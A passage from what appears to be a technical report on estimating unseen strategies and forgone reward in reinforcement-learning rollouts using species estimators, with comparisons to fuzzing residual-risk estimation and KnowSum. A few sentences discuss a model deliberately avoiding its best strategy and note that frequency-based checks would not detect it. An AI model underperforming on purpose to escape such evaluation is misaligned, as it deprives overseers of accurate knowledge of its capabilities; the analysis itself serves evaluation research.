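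A better estimator would not close much of this gap. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that for any estimator of the missing mass, some distribution makes the expected squared error at least about 1/(4n). At n = 1,000, that is a typical error of 0.016, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.02. The proof relies on a distribution with about half its probability on very rare items. A sample with only 20 singletons makes such a distribution implausible, but a guarantee for all distributions has to cover it.

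The error also has a general upper bound. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) analyses many kinds of leave-one-out estimators. Its main bound, as quoted by Yi (2026) in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, is that the expected squared error is at most 1/(2n) + 3γ, where γ is the average change in the target when one draw is deleted. The bound allows targets weighted by any number between 0 and 1, so it should cover rewards. Deleting a rollout changes the missing reward mass only if its strategy was a singleton, and the average change is at most 1/n. The typical error is then at most √(3.5/n) for any distribution, or about 0.06 for 1,000 rollouts.

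### Why a tiny missing reward mass can hide a large forgone reward

The policy could gain 0.10 by always using the best strategy in the sample. If an unseen strategy is worth 1, the forgone reward is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Even if the estimate of 0.005 is exactly right, the evaluator can't tell from the sample which case holds, because the unseen strategy could be as rare as strategy D in the program-optimising example, at one in a million.

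The missing reward mass weights each strategy by its present probability, which is what training changes. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the policy has moved. By a standard result, the best policy under this objective gives each strategy a probability proportional to

p(s) × e^(r(s)/β).

With β = 0.05, the value that Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used in *Select and Improve*, a strategy worth 1 gains on one worth 0.40 by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. In the example, the one-in-a-million strategy would end up with a probability of 31%. The average reward would rise to 0.58, compared with 0.39 if the strategy did not exist. (GRPO also rescales the rewards, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.)

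Training can reinforce the strategy only after sampling it, but a training run draws far more rollouts than most evaluators do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 768 rollouts per training step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. If the one-in-a-million strategy were available on every prompt, a run of this length would have a 29% chance of finding it at least once, compared with 0.1% for the evaluator's sample.

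Experiments differ on how far training can go beyond what a model already does. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught a small model two strategies for solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first the model used one or the other at random and solved about 80% of problems. With reinforcement learning, it learned which strategy suited which problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on harder puzzles. Models with only one strategy levelled off at about 60% and 50%. No new strategy appeared in any run. A sample of rollouts from the first model would have revealed the reward it was missing, because it used both strategies often.

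Sun and colleagues found a much larger change. They wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, and their starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If these 12,800 attempts are treated as independent, the average success rate was at most 0.023%, with 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to pass-or-fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly. The final model solved the whole family of puzzles, which means training raised the success rate by a factor of more than 4,000.

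*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with another small model, which learned a very improbable behaviour from detailed rewards but not from sparse ones. How much more probable a strategy can become therefore depends partly on the training method, and the frequency counts contain no information about that method. It is also unclear whether Sun and colleagues' model could carry out the winning approach before training. If it couldn't, the forgone reward would understate the possible gain from training, because it covers only strategies already within the model's ability.

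### What counts as one strategy

So far the evaluator has had a reliable way to sort the rollouts. The same 1,000 rollouts give very different answers under other groupings.

| Grouping | Singletons | Estimated missing mass | Estimated missing reward mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every distinct text is a strategy | 1,000 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The grouping used above | 20 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Five broad classes, all common | 0 | 0 | 0 |

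Each row gives a good answer for a different definition of a strategy. If every distinct text counts as a strategy, the next rollout will almost certainly be new, and it will earn 0.30 on average, like any other rollout. If strategies are grouped into five broad classes, the next rollout will almost certainly fall into a class already seen. Merging strategies can lower the true missing mass and missing reward mass but never raise them, because every strategy in an unseen class is also unseen.

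Estimates of the number of strategies are even worse at the extremes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats the different meanings of a language model's answers as species. Its Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, and equals the number already seen when no meaning appears exactly once.

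An evaluator can even make the sample look complete in advance by defining only a few classes. A bound in *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) implies that with N classes, the expected missing mass after n draws is at most N/(e × n). For five classes and 1,000 rollouts, the bound is about 0.0018, regardless of the policy or the task.

Coarse classes can also hide forgone reward. Suppose the one-in-a-million strategy worth 1 falls into the same broad class as the common strategy worth 0.40. The class's average reward is still 0.40 to five decimal places. The evaluator has seen the class hundreds of times, finds nothing missing, and calculates a forgone reward of 0.10. The 3/n limit on scores above 0.40 is more robust because it needs no grouping, but it limits only how often the policy scores that high now.

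A language model can do the sorting. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to group the rollouts for each problem, so that training could give extra weight to correct solutions with rare strategies. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong in the same group even if one shows more working, while a solution by factoring belongs in another. For mathematics, they instructed the model to separate solutions only when their overall strategies were completely distinct, which favours broad groups.

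The judge read all the solutions to a problem at once, which is feasible for the eight that Hu and colleagues sampled in training. An evaluator with 1,000 long rollouts would probably have to sort them in batches and then match the classes across batches, and each failed match could create a false singleton. Hu and colleagues also warn that the judge may group solutions wrongly when lines of reasoning overlap.

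They also compared the model's rollouts with human strategies. For 20 hard competition problems, they collected published solutions and merged those that shared a core idea. On a geometry problem, 32 rollouts from the original model covered two of the five known methods, and after training that rewarded rare strategies, the model covered all five. On a combinatorics problem, coverage rose from one of four methods to three. The trained model covered more methods than the original on four of the 20 problems, including these two, and equally many on the other 16. Such a list can reveal missing strategies that frequency counts cannot, but only those someone has already thought of.

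The evaluator could also drop the classes and measure how similar rollouts are. Call a rollout isolated if no other rollout lies within a chosen distance of it. The sum of the isolated rollouts' rewards, divided by n, estimates the reward the policy earns from rollouts unlike any in the sample. Deleting one rollout again changes the target by at most 1/n on average, so the error bound Yi quotes should apply too.

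*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) studies the unweighted version. It offers estimators of the probability that a new draw lands far from a given sample, but shows that the average of this probability over all possible samples is hard to estimate in general. Yi considers a related quantity, the chance that a new draw resembles something seen exactly k times, and proves that overlapping neighbourhoods worsen the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. The evaluator still has to choose a distance that is neither so small that every rollout is isolated nor so large that none is.

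### Earlier ways of weighting what is missing

Statisticians had already generalised the missing mass in several ways. *Missing g-mass* (Chandra and Thangaraj, 2021) replaces each unseen item's probability p with a function g(p) and sums the results. If g(p) = p, the sum is the ordinary missing mass, and if g(p) = −p log p, it is the unseen items' contribution to the distribution's entropy. The paper uses these sums to study the shape of the unseen part, such as how far it is from uniform. But no choice of g gives the missing reward mass, because two strategies that each have a probability of one in 10,000 must have the same g(p), even if one earns 1 and the other 0.

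A database method from *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (Chung, Mortensen and colleagues, 2015) comes closer. The paper estimates totals, such as the number of people employed by US technology companies, from lists that omit some of the companies. One of its estimators multiplies the estimated number of missing companies by the average value of the singletons. Large, famous companies appear on many lists, so they are rarely singletons, which makes the singletons a better guide to the missing companies than the whole sample. In the rollout example, the product is 20 × 0.25 = 5. This estimates the total reward of the unseen strategies, counting each once, whereas the missing reward mass weights each by its probability.

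Their method still assumes that unseen cases resemble rarely seen ones. This is plausible for employee numbers, since a giant company would be hard to overlook. It is also plausible for a policy whose earlier training made good strategies common, but a model that deliberately avoids its best strategy would violate the assumption.

Chung and colleagues also discuss maximum values, the part of their work closest to forgone reward. They remark that estimating a maximum seems impossible at first glance, and offer a more modest rule. They divide the observed values into ranges and estimate how many items are missing from each. If the estimate for the highest range is zero, they report the highest observed value as the true maximum. In the example, a range around 0.40 contains one very common strategy and no singletons, so the rule would give 0.40 as the maximum. The rule does not cover the interval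 from 0.40 to 1, where there are no observations. They do not claim to predict extremely rare, "black-swan-like" items.

The closest precedent for the reward-weighted estimator is Good-UCB, an algorithm that Sébastien Bubeck, Damien Ernst and Aurélien Garivier developed in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*. Their problem came from electricity grids, where operators have perhaps tens of minutes to find the failures that could bring down a network, and may have more than 100,000 candidates to simulate. Different engineering assumptions lead to different ways of sampling candidates, and the operators need to decide which one to use for the next draw.

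For each source i, Good-UCB counts the "interesting" items, here the dangerous failures, that have appeared exactly once in the draws from all sources together, with that one appearance coming from source i. It divides this number by nᵢ, the number of draws from the source. If there is only one source, this is the reward-weighted estimator with rewards of 0 and 1. The algorithm then adds a bonus for uncertainty and draws from the source with the highest score:

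score = (interesting singletons from source i)/nᵢ + C × √(log(4t)/nᵢ),

where t is the total number of draws so far and C is a constant. The bonus is largest for sources that the algorithm has rarely tried, so an unlucky start does not rule a source out. A poor choice also costs less than in most problems of this kind, because the items that the algorithm failed to collect are still there to find later.

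Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier tested Good-UCB on seven simulated sources, whose share of interesting items ranged from 51.2% down to 0.8%. It found these items considerably faster than sampling the sources in turn, though more slowly than an ideal strategy with access to what each source had left. It also beat sampling in turn when the sources overlapped, a case their proofs do not cover.

An evaluator could treat several prompts or sampling temperatures as the sources and call a strategy interesting if it earns more than 0.40. After 1,000 rollouts like those in the example, the first part of the score would be zero. The bonus would be about 0.38 with the constant from one of the proofs, about 4.2. The simulations used smaller constants, from 0.5 down to 0.02, which would give bonuses from 0.05 down to 0.002. Until some source produces an interesting strategy, the algorithm therefore chooses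 sources only by how often it has tried each one, and the singletons don't affect the choice. Good-UCB also requires each source's distribution to stay fixed, which is reasonable for a list of possible grid failures but not for a policy still in training.

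## Software fuzzing: estimating the risk of bugs not yet found

A policy changes during training, and a single rollout can combine several tactics, so an evaluator often cannot assume a fixed distribution or one strategy per rollout. Software testers face both difficulties in *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash or misbehave. A fuzzer, the tool that generates the inputs, may try a billion of them in a week without finding a bug. The tester then has to estimate how likely the next input is to trigger one.

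Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated fuzzing as an unseen-species problem. Each input corresponds to a trapped animal, and its species is the program behaviour that the tester records, such as the path the input took through the code.

### From unseen code to unseen bugs

The chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug is the *residual risk*. A run without bugs gives no direct estimate of it. If we give a buggy input a reward of 1 and every other input a reward of 0, no singleton has any reward, so the reward-weighted estimate is zero whether the run lasted for ten inputs or ten billion. Testers therefore rely on upper limits that they can estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, write the argument as a chain:

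chance that the next input reveals a new bug ≤ chance that it covers something new ≤ expected number of new elements it covers.

An element is any piece of behaviour that the tester records, such as a block of code or a detected bug. The first inequality holds because a new bug is itself something new, provided the tester's tools can detect it. The second holds because an input that covers anything new covers at least one new element. The expected number of new elements can far exceed the chance of covering something new. Suppose the next input has a 1% chance of entering an unexplored region and covering 1,000 new blocks of code, and otherwise covers nothing new. The chance of covering something new is 0.01, but the expected number of new elements is 10. If the tester records exactly one path per input, the two are equal, and the Good–Turing formula estimates both.

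Böhme recorded paths this way while running American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), then a leading fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. AFL found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours and about 150 more in the next 12.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
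| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Without such estimates, a tester would probably go by the time since the last discovery. Discoveries were slowing down, but the time since the last one was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which would suggest they were speeding up. The chance of a discovery inferred from these waiting times could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds, whereas the Good–Turing estimate declined fairly smoothly.

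The estimated share of paths already found, which comes from Chao's bound, was less reliable. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes. The estimate after 24 hours implied a total of only about 5,200 paths (calculated for this report from Böhme's counts), so the true share at that point was at most about 94%.

These figures apply only to inputs that AFL can generate by mutating its starting files. Programs often check for a "magic number", a specific sequence of bytes that identifies the file type, and do little if it is missing. A fuzzer that almost never produces the right bytes will trigger almost none of the behaviour that follows the check. Böhme compares this to a global survey of rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

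### A sampler that learns

*Blackbox* fuzzers mutate a fixed set of starting files, or seeds, so the distribution of the inputs they generate stays the same throughout a run. *Greybox* fuzzers such as AFL monitor which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer adds that input to the seeds and later mutates it. Behaviour close to the new seed becomes easier to reach, so the chance of finding a given bug tends to rise during the run. Standard estimators assume this chance is constant, and testers call the resulting error *adaptive bias*.

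An invented example shows how much too low the Good–Turing estimate can be. A greybox fuzzer has generated a million inputs, and the last of them took path A, the only path that has occurred just once. Good–Turing therefore puts the chance of another new path at one in a million. But if the fuzzer now chooses A as its seed one time in ten, and one mutation of A in a hundred leads to an unseen path B, the chance of a new path is at least one in a thousand. The estimate is at least 1,000 times too low because practically all the data come from before the fuzzer had an easy way to reach B.

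The libjpeg-turbo run had sudden jumps of this kind. After ten minutes, AFL had executed 70.5% of the library's statements. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Later, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it surged shortly before the six-hour mark.

Böhme argued that this bias fades because, as discoveries become rarer, the fuzzer cycles through the same seeds for hours and behaves more and more like a blackbox fuzzer. A later mathematical analysis, summarised in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021), supports this argument under assumptions Liyanage calls realistic. But the bias may take a long time to fade. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the true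 risk in greybox runs. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level. In the 2018 study, by contrast, the estimators had seemed to perform well despite the adaptation.

A more extreme kind of adaptation makes the estimators useless. Some fuzzers analyse the program's code and construct each input to take a new path. Every path in the sample is then a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new path is 100%, even after the fuzzer has covered every path. Böhme therefore excludes these fuzzers from the framework. Training that rewards a policy for rare strategies, such as the method of Hu and colleagues, makes the policy somewhat more like these fuzzers.

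### Correcting for adaptation

Ecologists sometimes adapt their sampling too, such as by searching more thoroughly around a rare plant they have found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that they correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample. Developers of a language model could weight their existing rollouts in a similar way, since they can compute the probability that each version of the model gives to any text. This would not tell them the reward of a strategy that no version has produced.

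Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz proposed two corrections for greybox fuzzers. The *reset* estimator counts singletons only among the inputs generated since a recent seed arrived, because the distribution stays constant between one new seed and the next. The *mean local* estimator keeps separate counts for each seed and averages the results:

chance of something new ≈ Σ q × (singletons among the seed's inputs)/(number of the seed's inputs),

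where the sum runs over all seeds and q is the chance that the fuzzer picks that seed next. A seed that the fuzzer has not yet mutated gets a high default value, since it has no counts. In the example with paths A and B, this default would make the estimate too high instead of too low. In the 2021 experiments, the mean local estimator almost never underestimated the chance of a new discovery.

Lee and Böhme later tested both estimators on eight programs. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average (geometric mean). This may be partly because the estimator, in the form they give, counts recent singletons but divides by the number of inputs in the entire run. The mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70 on average (also a geometric mean). On the database program Sqlite3, its average estimate was above 4, although a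 probability cannot exceed 1. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but a tester relying on an estimate 70 times too high would seldom be able to stop.

Other work tries to remove the effect of adaptation from the data. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues forecast how fast a fuzzer will find new code later in a run. They take many short stretches of the run so far, in each of which the distribution changes little, and shuffle the observations within each stretch so that it resembles the output of a fixed sampler with the same average distribution. They estimate the discovery rate at each point from the singletons and doubletons, and plot the estimates against the length of the run on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to forecast later rates. Compared with a standard formula that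 ignores adaptation, the method reduced the error at least tenfold on four of five programs. Its advantage was clearest in long forecasts, such as those extending up to three times the length of the existing run.

The straight line is an observed pattern that has not been proved, although Liyanage had seen something similar in the earlier work. For most programs, lines fitted to 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the discovery probability. Such a forecast assumes that the fuzzer will keep learning as it has so far.

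A policy in training raises the same issue, because its log mixes rollouts from many versions of the policy. Pausing training and sampling from one version restores the fixed distribution, but the estimate then applies only to that version. A developer who has only the log could follow the idea behind the reset estimator and use only the rollouts since the last update, which would leave 768 in a run like that of Sun and colleagues. Böhme's reason for expecting the bias to fade does not apply to training. A greybox fuzzer keeps its old seeds, so it can still reach what it has found, whereas training can make strategies rarer, as it apparently did in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

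### False peaks

Testers also want to know how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) first looked for this limit directly by examining week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. Coverage levelled off on only one program. On most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time added about the same amount of coverage.

They then applied seven species estimators, including versions of Chao's, to 30 week-long runs on each of six programs. The table gives averages for the number of basic blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches.

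| Program | Blocks found after one day | Seven estimates of the total, after one day | Blocks found after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, a week of fuzzing found more blocks than any of the seven estimators had predicted for an unlimited run. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after points on a mountain that look like the summit from below. On gif2png and jsoncpp, all the estimators indicated after one day that nothing was left to find.

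Adaptation cannot fully explain why the estimates were unreliable. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated a fixed sampler by drawing at random from the frequencies recorded over the week, so the total number of blocks was known and the distribution never changed. The estimates were again unreliable until the simulated run reached about a tenth of the length needed to find every block. After that, they were accurate to within 3%. As with Shakespeare's vocabulary, species too rare to appear in the sample can make an estimate of the total too low even if the sampler never adapts.

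A software tester can count all the blocks in a program's code, whereas someone evaluating a policy has no comparable list of strategies to count. The tester can also try to work out which blocks are reachable, although this too is inaccurate. In a set of 138 open-source projects, an automatic analysis usually classified fewer functions as reachable than fuzzing had already reached.

If bias fades during a run, it might be possible to tell from the frequency counts when it has become small enough. In a 2023 thesis, Liyanage proposed waiting until the number of singletons has fallen to the number of doubletons. Suppose all species are equally common and each has turned up λ times on average. The expected numbers of unseen species, singletons and doubletons are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Singletons and doubletons are equal when λ = 2, and from then on the expected number of unseen species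 is at most half the expected number of singletons.

Real species are not equally common, and the rule fails for the earlier program-optimising example. The 200 rollouts very probably contain no singletons or doubletons, so the two counts both equal zero, but strategy D is still unseen. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) accept that exceptions are possible but expect them to be rare in software. A policy that relies heavily on a few strategies may be such an exception.

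Their study is a registered report, which sets out a plan before the results exist. They define adaptive bias as the difference in how many new elements the next input finds with feedback on and with it off. They will run the same fuzzer both ways, 30 times per program for at least a week each time, and check whether the two estimates of the total agree once the number of singletons equals the number of doubletons. Agreement would not show that either estimate is right, so they will also use ten artificial programs whose reachable code is known by construction.

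Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan a simpler check for real programs. Testers often group inputs by time, treating everything from a 15-minute period as one observation. If switching to 60-minute periods changes the estimated total much, the estimator is probably unreliable. An evaluator could run the same check on rollouts by grouping them into batches of different sizes.

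### Elements that occur together

So far each input has mostly counted as one species. If the tester records blocks of code as species instead, a single input covers many at once, and the blocks are far from independent because some can run only after others. Lee and Böhme illustrate the problem with an imaginary program in which most inputs cover only 20 to 30 blocks, but a few enter a rarely used part and cover about 1,000.

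| Runs so far | Blocks seen in exactly one run | Good–Turing | Runs containing such a block | Ma–Chao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 189 | 1,019 | 5.39 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

The hundredth run is the first to enter the rarely used part, and it raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of runs, jumps from 0.04 to 10.21. This is a possible, though very unstable, estimate of the number of new blocks in the next run, but it can't be the chance of finding anything new because a probability can't exceed 1.

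The *Ma–Chao estimator* counts runs instead of blocks:

chance of something new ≈ (number of runs that contain at least one singleton)/(number of runs).

The hundredth run then adds only one to the count, no matter how many new blocks it covers, and the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Ma and Chao were considering a form of Chinese poem with four lines of seven characters, where several rare characters may appear in the same line.

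The leave-one-out argument for Good–Turing also explains this formula, because a run contains a singleton exactly when it covers something that no other run does. The argument requires the runs to be independent, but blocks within a run can depend on each other in any way.

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimators on eight widely used programs, with the fuzzer's feedback switched off so that the distribution stayed fixed. To find the true chance of covering something new at any point, they ran the fuzzer for as many inputs again and counted how many did so. They repeated each 24-hour experiment 20 times.

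| Program | Blocks of code | Ma–Chao error as a share of Good–Turing error |
|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 58,253 | 2% |
| Freetype2 | 46,051 | 7% |
| Libxml2 | 93,858 | 8% |
| Libjpeg | 36,840 | 13% |
| Zlib | 1,775 | 25% |
| Libpcap | 14,355 | 35% |
| Jsoncpp | 8,780 | 71% |
| Libpng | 10,463 | 95% |

The median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's, and the four largest programs improved the most. In one run on Freetype2, 425 blocks were singletons after 24 hours, but they came from only 59 inputs. When the fuzzer ran for as many inputs again, 58 of the new inputs covered something new. On Libpng, where the six remaining singletons came from six different inputs, the two estimators gave the same estimate.

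The difference affects the decision to stop fuzzing. On Sqlite3, the chance of discovering something new fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The Ma–Chao estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, but Good–Turing took almost six hours. In greybox runs, using Ma–Chao counts in the mean local estimator reduced the average overestimate from a factor of about 70 to about 33. The error is still large because correcting for blocks that occur together does not correct for adaptation.

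Even an accurate estimate of the chance of something new can far exceed the risk of a bug, because most newly reached code contains no bug. On four programs with bugs the fuzzer could find, the average Ma–Chao estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual risk, and the average Good–Turing estimate was roughly 125 to 3,600 times. Similarly, most new strategies may earn a policy no extra reward.

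### Rollouts that contain several tactics

A long rollout resembles a run of a large program. A model repairing software might reproduce the fault, read the logs, search the project's history and write a test in one attempt. An evaluator who treats these tactics as species must likewise choose whether to count tactics or rollouts.

In an invented example, 50 tactics each appear in exactly one of 1,000 independent rollouts. One unusual rollout, in which the model built its own debugging tool, contains 35 of them, and the other 15 are spread over nine rollouts. The Good–Turing estimate is 50/1,000, or 0.05 new tactics per further rollout. Only ten rollouts contain a tactic that appears in no other rollout, so the Ma–Chao estimate is that 10/1,000, or 1%, of further rollouts will include any new tactic.

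Rewards can be included as before. If the ten rollouts earned a total reward of 3, then 3/1,000 = 0.003 estimates how much of the policy's average reward comes from rollouts with at least one new tactic. The leave-one-out proof still works, with each rollout contributing its reward if it contains a singleton. However, a rollout that succeeds by a familiar method and includes one new but useless step counts with its full reward, so the estimate does not isolate the value of the new tactics.

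Counting rollouts also partly solves the problem of deciding what to treat as one tactic. Lee and Böhme prove that a tester can ignore a block without changing the estimate if, whenever that block is a singleton, another singleton appears in the same run. This let them drop an average of 43% of the blocks. Similarly, an evaluator who splits one tactic into five steps that always occur together may get five times as many singletons, but the number of rollouts that contain a singleton stays the same. Splitting a tactic into alternative versions still creates false singletons, as variant spellings did in Shakespeare.

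Neither estimator detects new combinations of familiar tactics. If a model often searches the project's history and often writes tests, but never does both in one attempt, neither tactic is a singleton, and the counts would not reflect a large reward that requires both. The evaluator could treat each pair of tactics as a species, but 50 tactics form 1,225 possible pairs, many of which would be rare or absent just because there are so many.

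### Adapting to find more

A greybox fuzzer adapts to find more paths, which makes errors in the estimate fairly easy to detect. If the estimate was too low, a longer run finds more new paths than expected. Both Böhme and *Assurances in Software Testing* suggest forecasting the next stretch of a run, comparing the forecast with what happens, and adjusting later estimates. This check would not expose a model that deliberately avoids a rewarded strategy. As long as the model kept avoiding it, the forecasts could match its later rollouts perfectly, leaving the evaluator no error to correct.

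## Language models: theorems not named and prompt instructions not tried

Researchers have also applied unseen-species estimators to language models. In the work described here, the models have no incentive to withhold answers, so any failure comes from the statistics or the sampling. One method, KnowSum, estimates how many facts a model could name but has not. Another, ε-estimation, comes closer to measuring forgone reward because it estimates how much untried instructions could improve a prompt.

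### How many theorems a model can name

Xiang Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced KnowSum in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. A model may be able to name a theorem but almost never do so. Li's team asked each of nine models, all since superseded, to list 20 theorems, 30,000 times over. They checked every name against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, discarded those they could not confirm, and merged different names for the same theorem. Each remaining theorem counts as a species.

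The team then counted how many theorems each model had named once, twice and so on. They used the smoothed Efron–Thisted estimator to forecast how many new theorems would appear in a further sample 100 times as large. They did the same for diseases, making 3,000 requests for 50 diseases each and checking the answers against a medical catalogue.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named | Share of diseases named |
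|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 97% |

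The estimates change the ranking of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li's team see this as support for the method, since GPT-4o is the stronger model and was trained on more text.

To test the estimator, they treated part of each model's answers as the sample and forecast how many new theorems the rest would contain. The sample was a half, a third or a quarter of the answers, so the rest was one, two or three times its size. They repeated each test on 100 random shuffles, and the forecasts closely matched the true numbers. This is good evidence that the method works when the forecast covers up to three times as many answers as the sample, but the totals in the table come from forecasts covering 100 times as many. They could have tested forecasts of that length on the same data by using about 300 of the 30,000 answers to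 predict the rest.

### Why a hundredfold forecast is unreliable

Theory gives little support for extrapolating so far, because the range Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu established for smoothed estimators grows only in proportion to log n. GPT-4o produced about 536,000 confirmed names, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 13. The constant of proportionality is not 1 in general, so 13 is not a strict limit, but a factor of 100 is well outside the range the tests covered.

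The formula itself shows what happens at this distance. For most models, Li's team used eight terms. With t = 100, the weights work out as

new theorems ≈ 7.7f₁ − 26.4f₂ + 52.4f₃ − 65.2f₄ + 52.0f₅ − 25.9f₆ + 7.4f₇ − 0.9f₈.

This calculation and the others in this part of the section are new. As t grows, the weights approach 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1, with the same alternating signs. They are already close to those values at t = 100, so any eight-term forecast levels off at about this point, whatever the data. Li's team chose t = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. The formula causes this levelling-off, so it does not show that the models were running out of theorems.

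The weights also make the forecast sensitive to chance. Each additional theorem that a model names exactly four times lowers the estimate by 65. The estimated totals of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo differ by 125, so two such theorems would be enough to reverse their order. If a model had named 16 theorems exactly four times, ordinary random variation in that count alone would move the estimate by about 260.

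Some of the estimated totals in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* contradict each other. Li's team counted theorems and also a wider category that included lemmas, laws, conjectures and other mathematical statements. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimates are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical statements of all kinds. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they are 515 and 478. For Mistral 7B, the estimates are 1,723 diseases affecting particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases in total. A category cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the errors in each pair of estimates must add up to at least the difference between them.

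When nearly every item is a singleton, the formula does little more than multiply the number of items by a constant. This happened in another KnowSum experiment, in which models answered 340 biomedical questions. Each correct answer earned a model the subject keywords of the documents linked to the question, and these keywords served as species. Mistral 7B earned 630 keywords, and the team used ten terms to estimate its total. If every keyword is a singleton, the ten-term formula multiplies the number seen by 10.47, which gives 6,596, the same as the team's estimate. For seven of the other eight models, the estimate is within 2% of the number seen times the multiplier for the number of terms used, which is 8.65 for eight terms and 6.80 for six. The estimated shares of keywords seen, from 10% to 15% across the nine models, therefore mostly reflect how many terms the team used.

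In a third experiment, Li's team asked each model 1,000 times to suggest an application of language models, and another 1,000 times to imagine a dream job for one. For most models, the suggestions that appeared made up about 23% of the estimated total. The team take this to mean that models typically express only a modest part of what they could generate. But the true share could be much lower. If the rare suggestions follow a power law and 71% of the distinct suggestions appeared only once, the team's six-term formula would give a share of 24%. The power-law forecast for a further sample 100 times as large gives a total 26 times the number seen, so the true share would be about 4%.

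### Lists and prompts

The 20 names in one answer are not independent draws. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 answers, which was about 5% of all the names it gave. If it had drawn each name independently, the theorem would have been missing from about a third of the answers. A model writing a list avoids repeating itself, so after the famous theorems it names less familiar ones.

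It is safer to treat each answer as the independent unit, as with Eriksson's days of trapping. This leaves 30,000 independent draws rather than 536,000, and the forecast is less precise if a model tends to name several rare theorems together.

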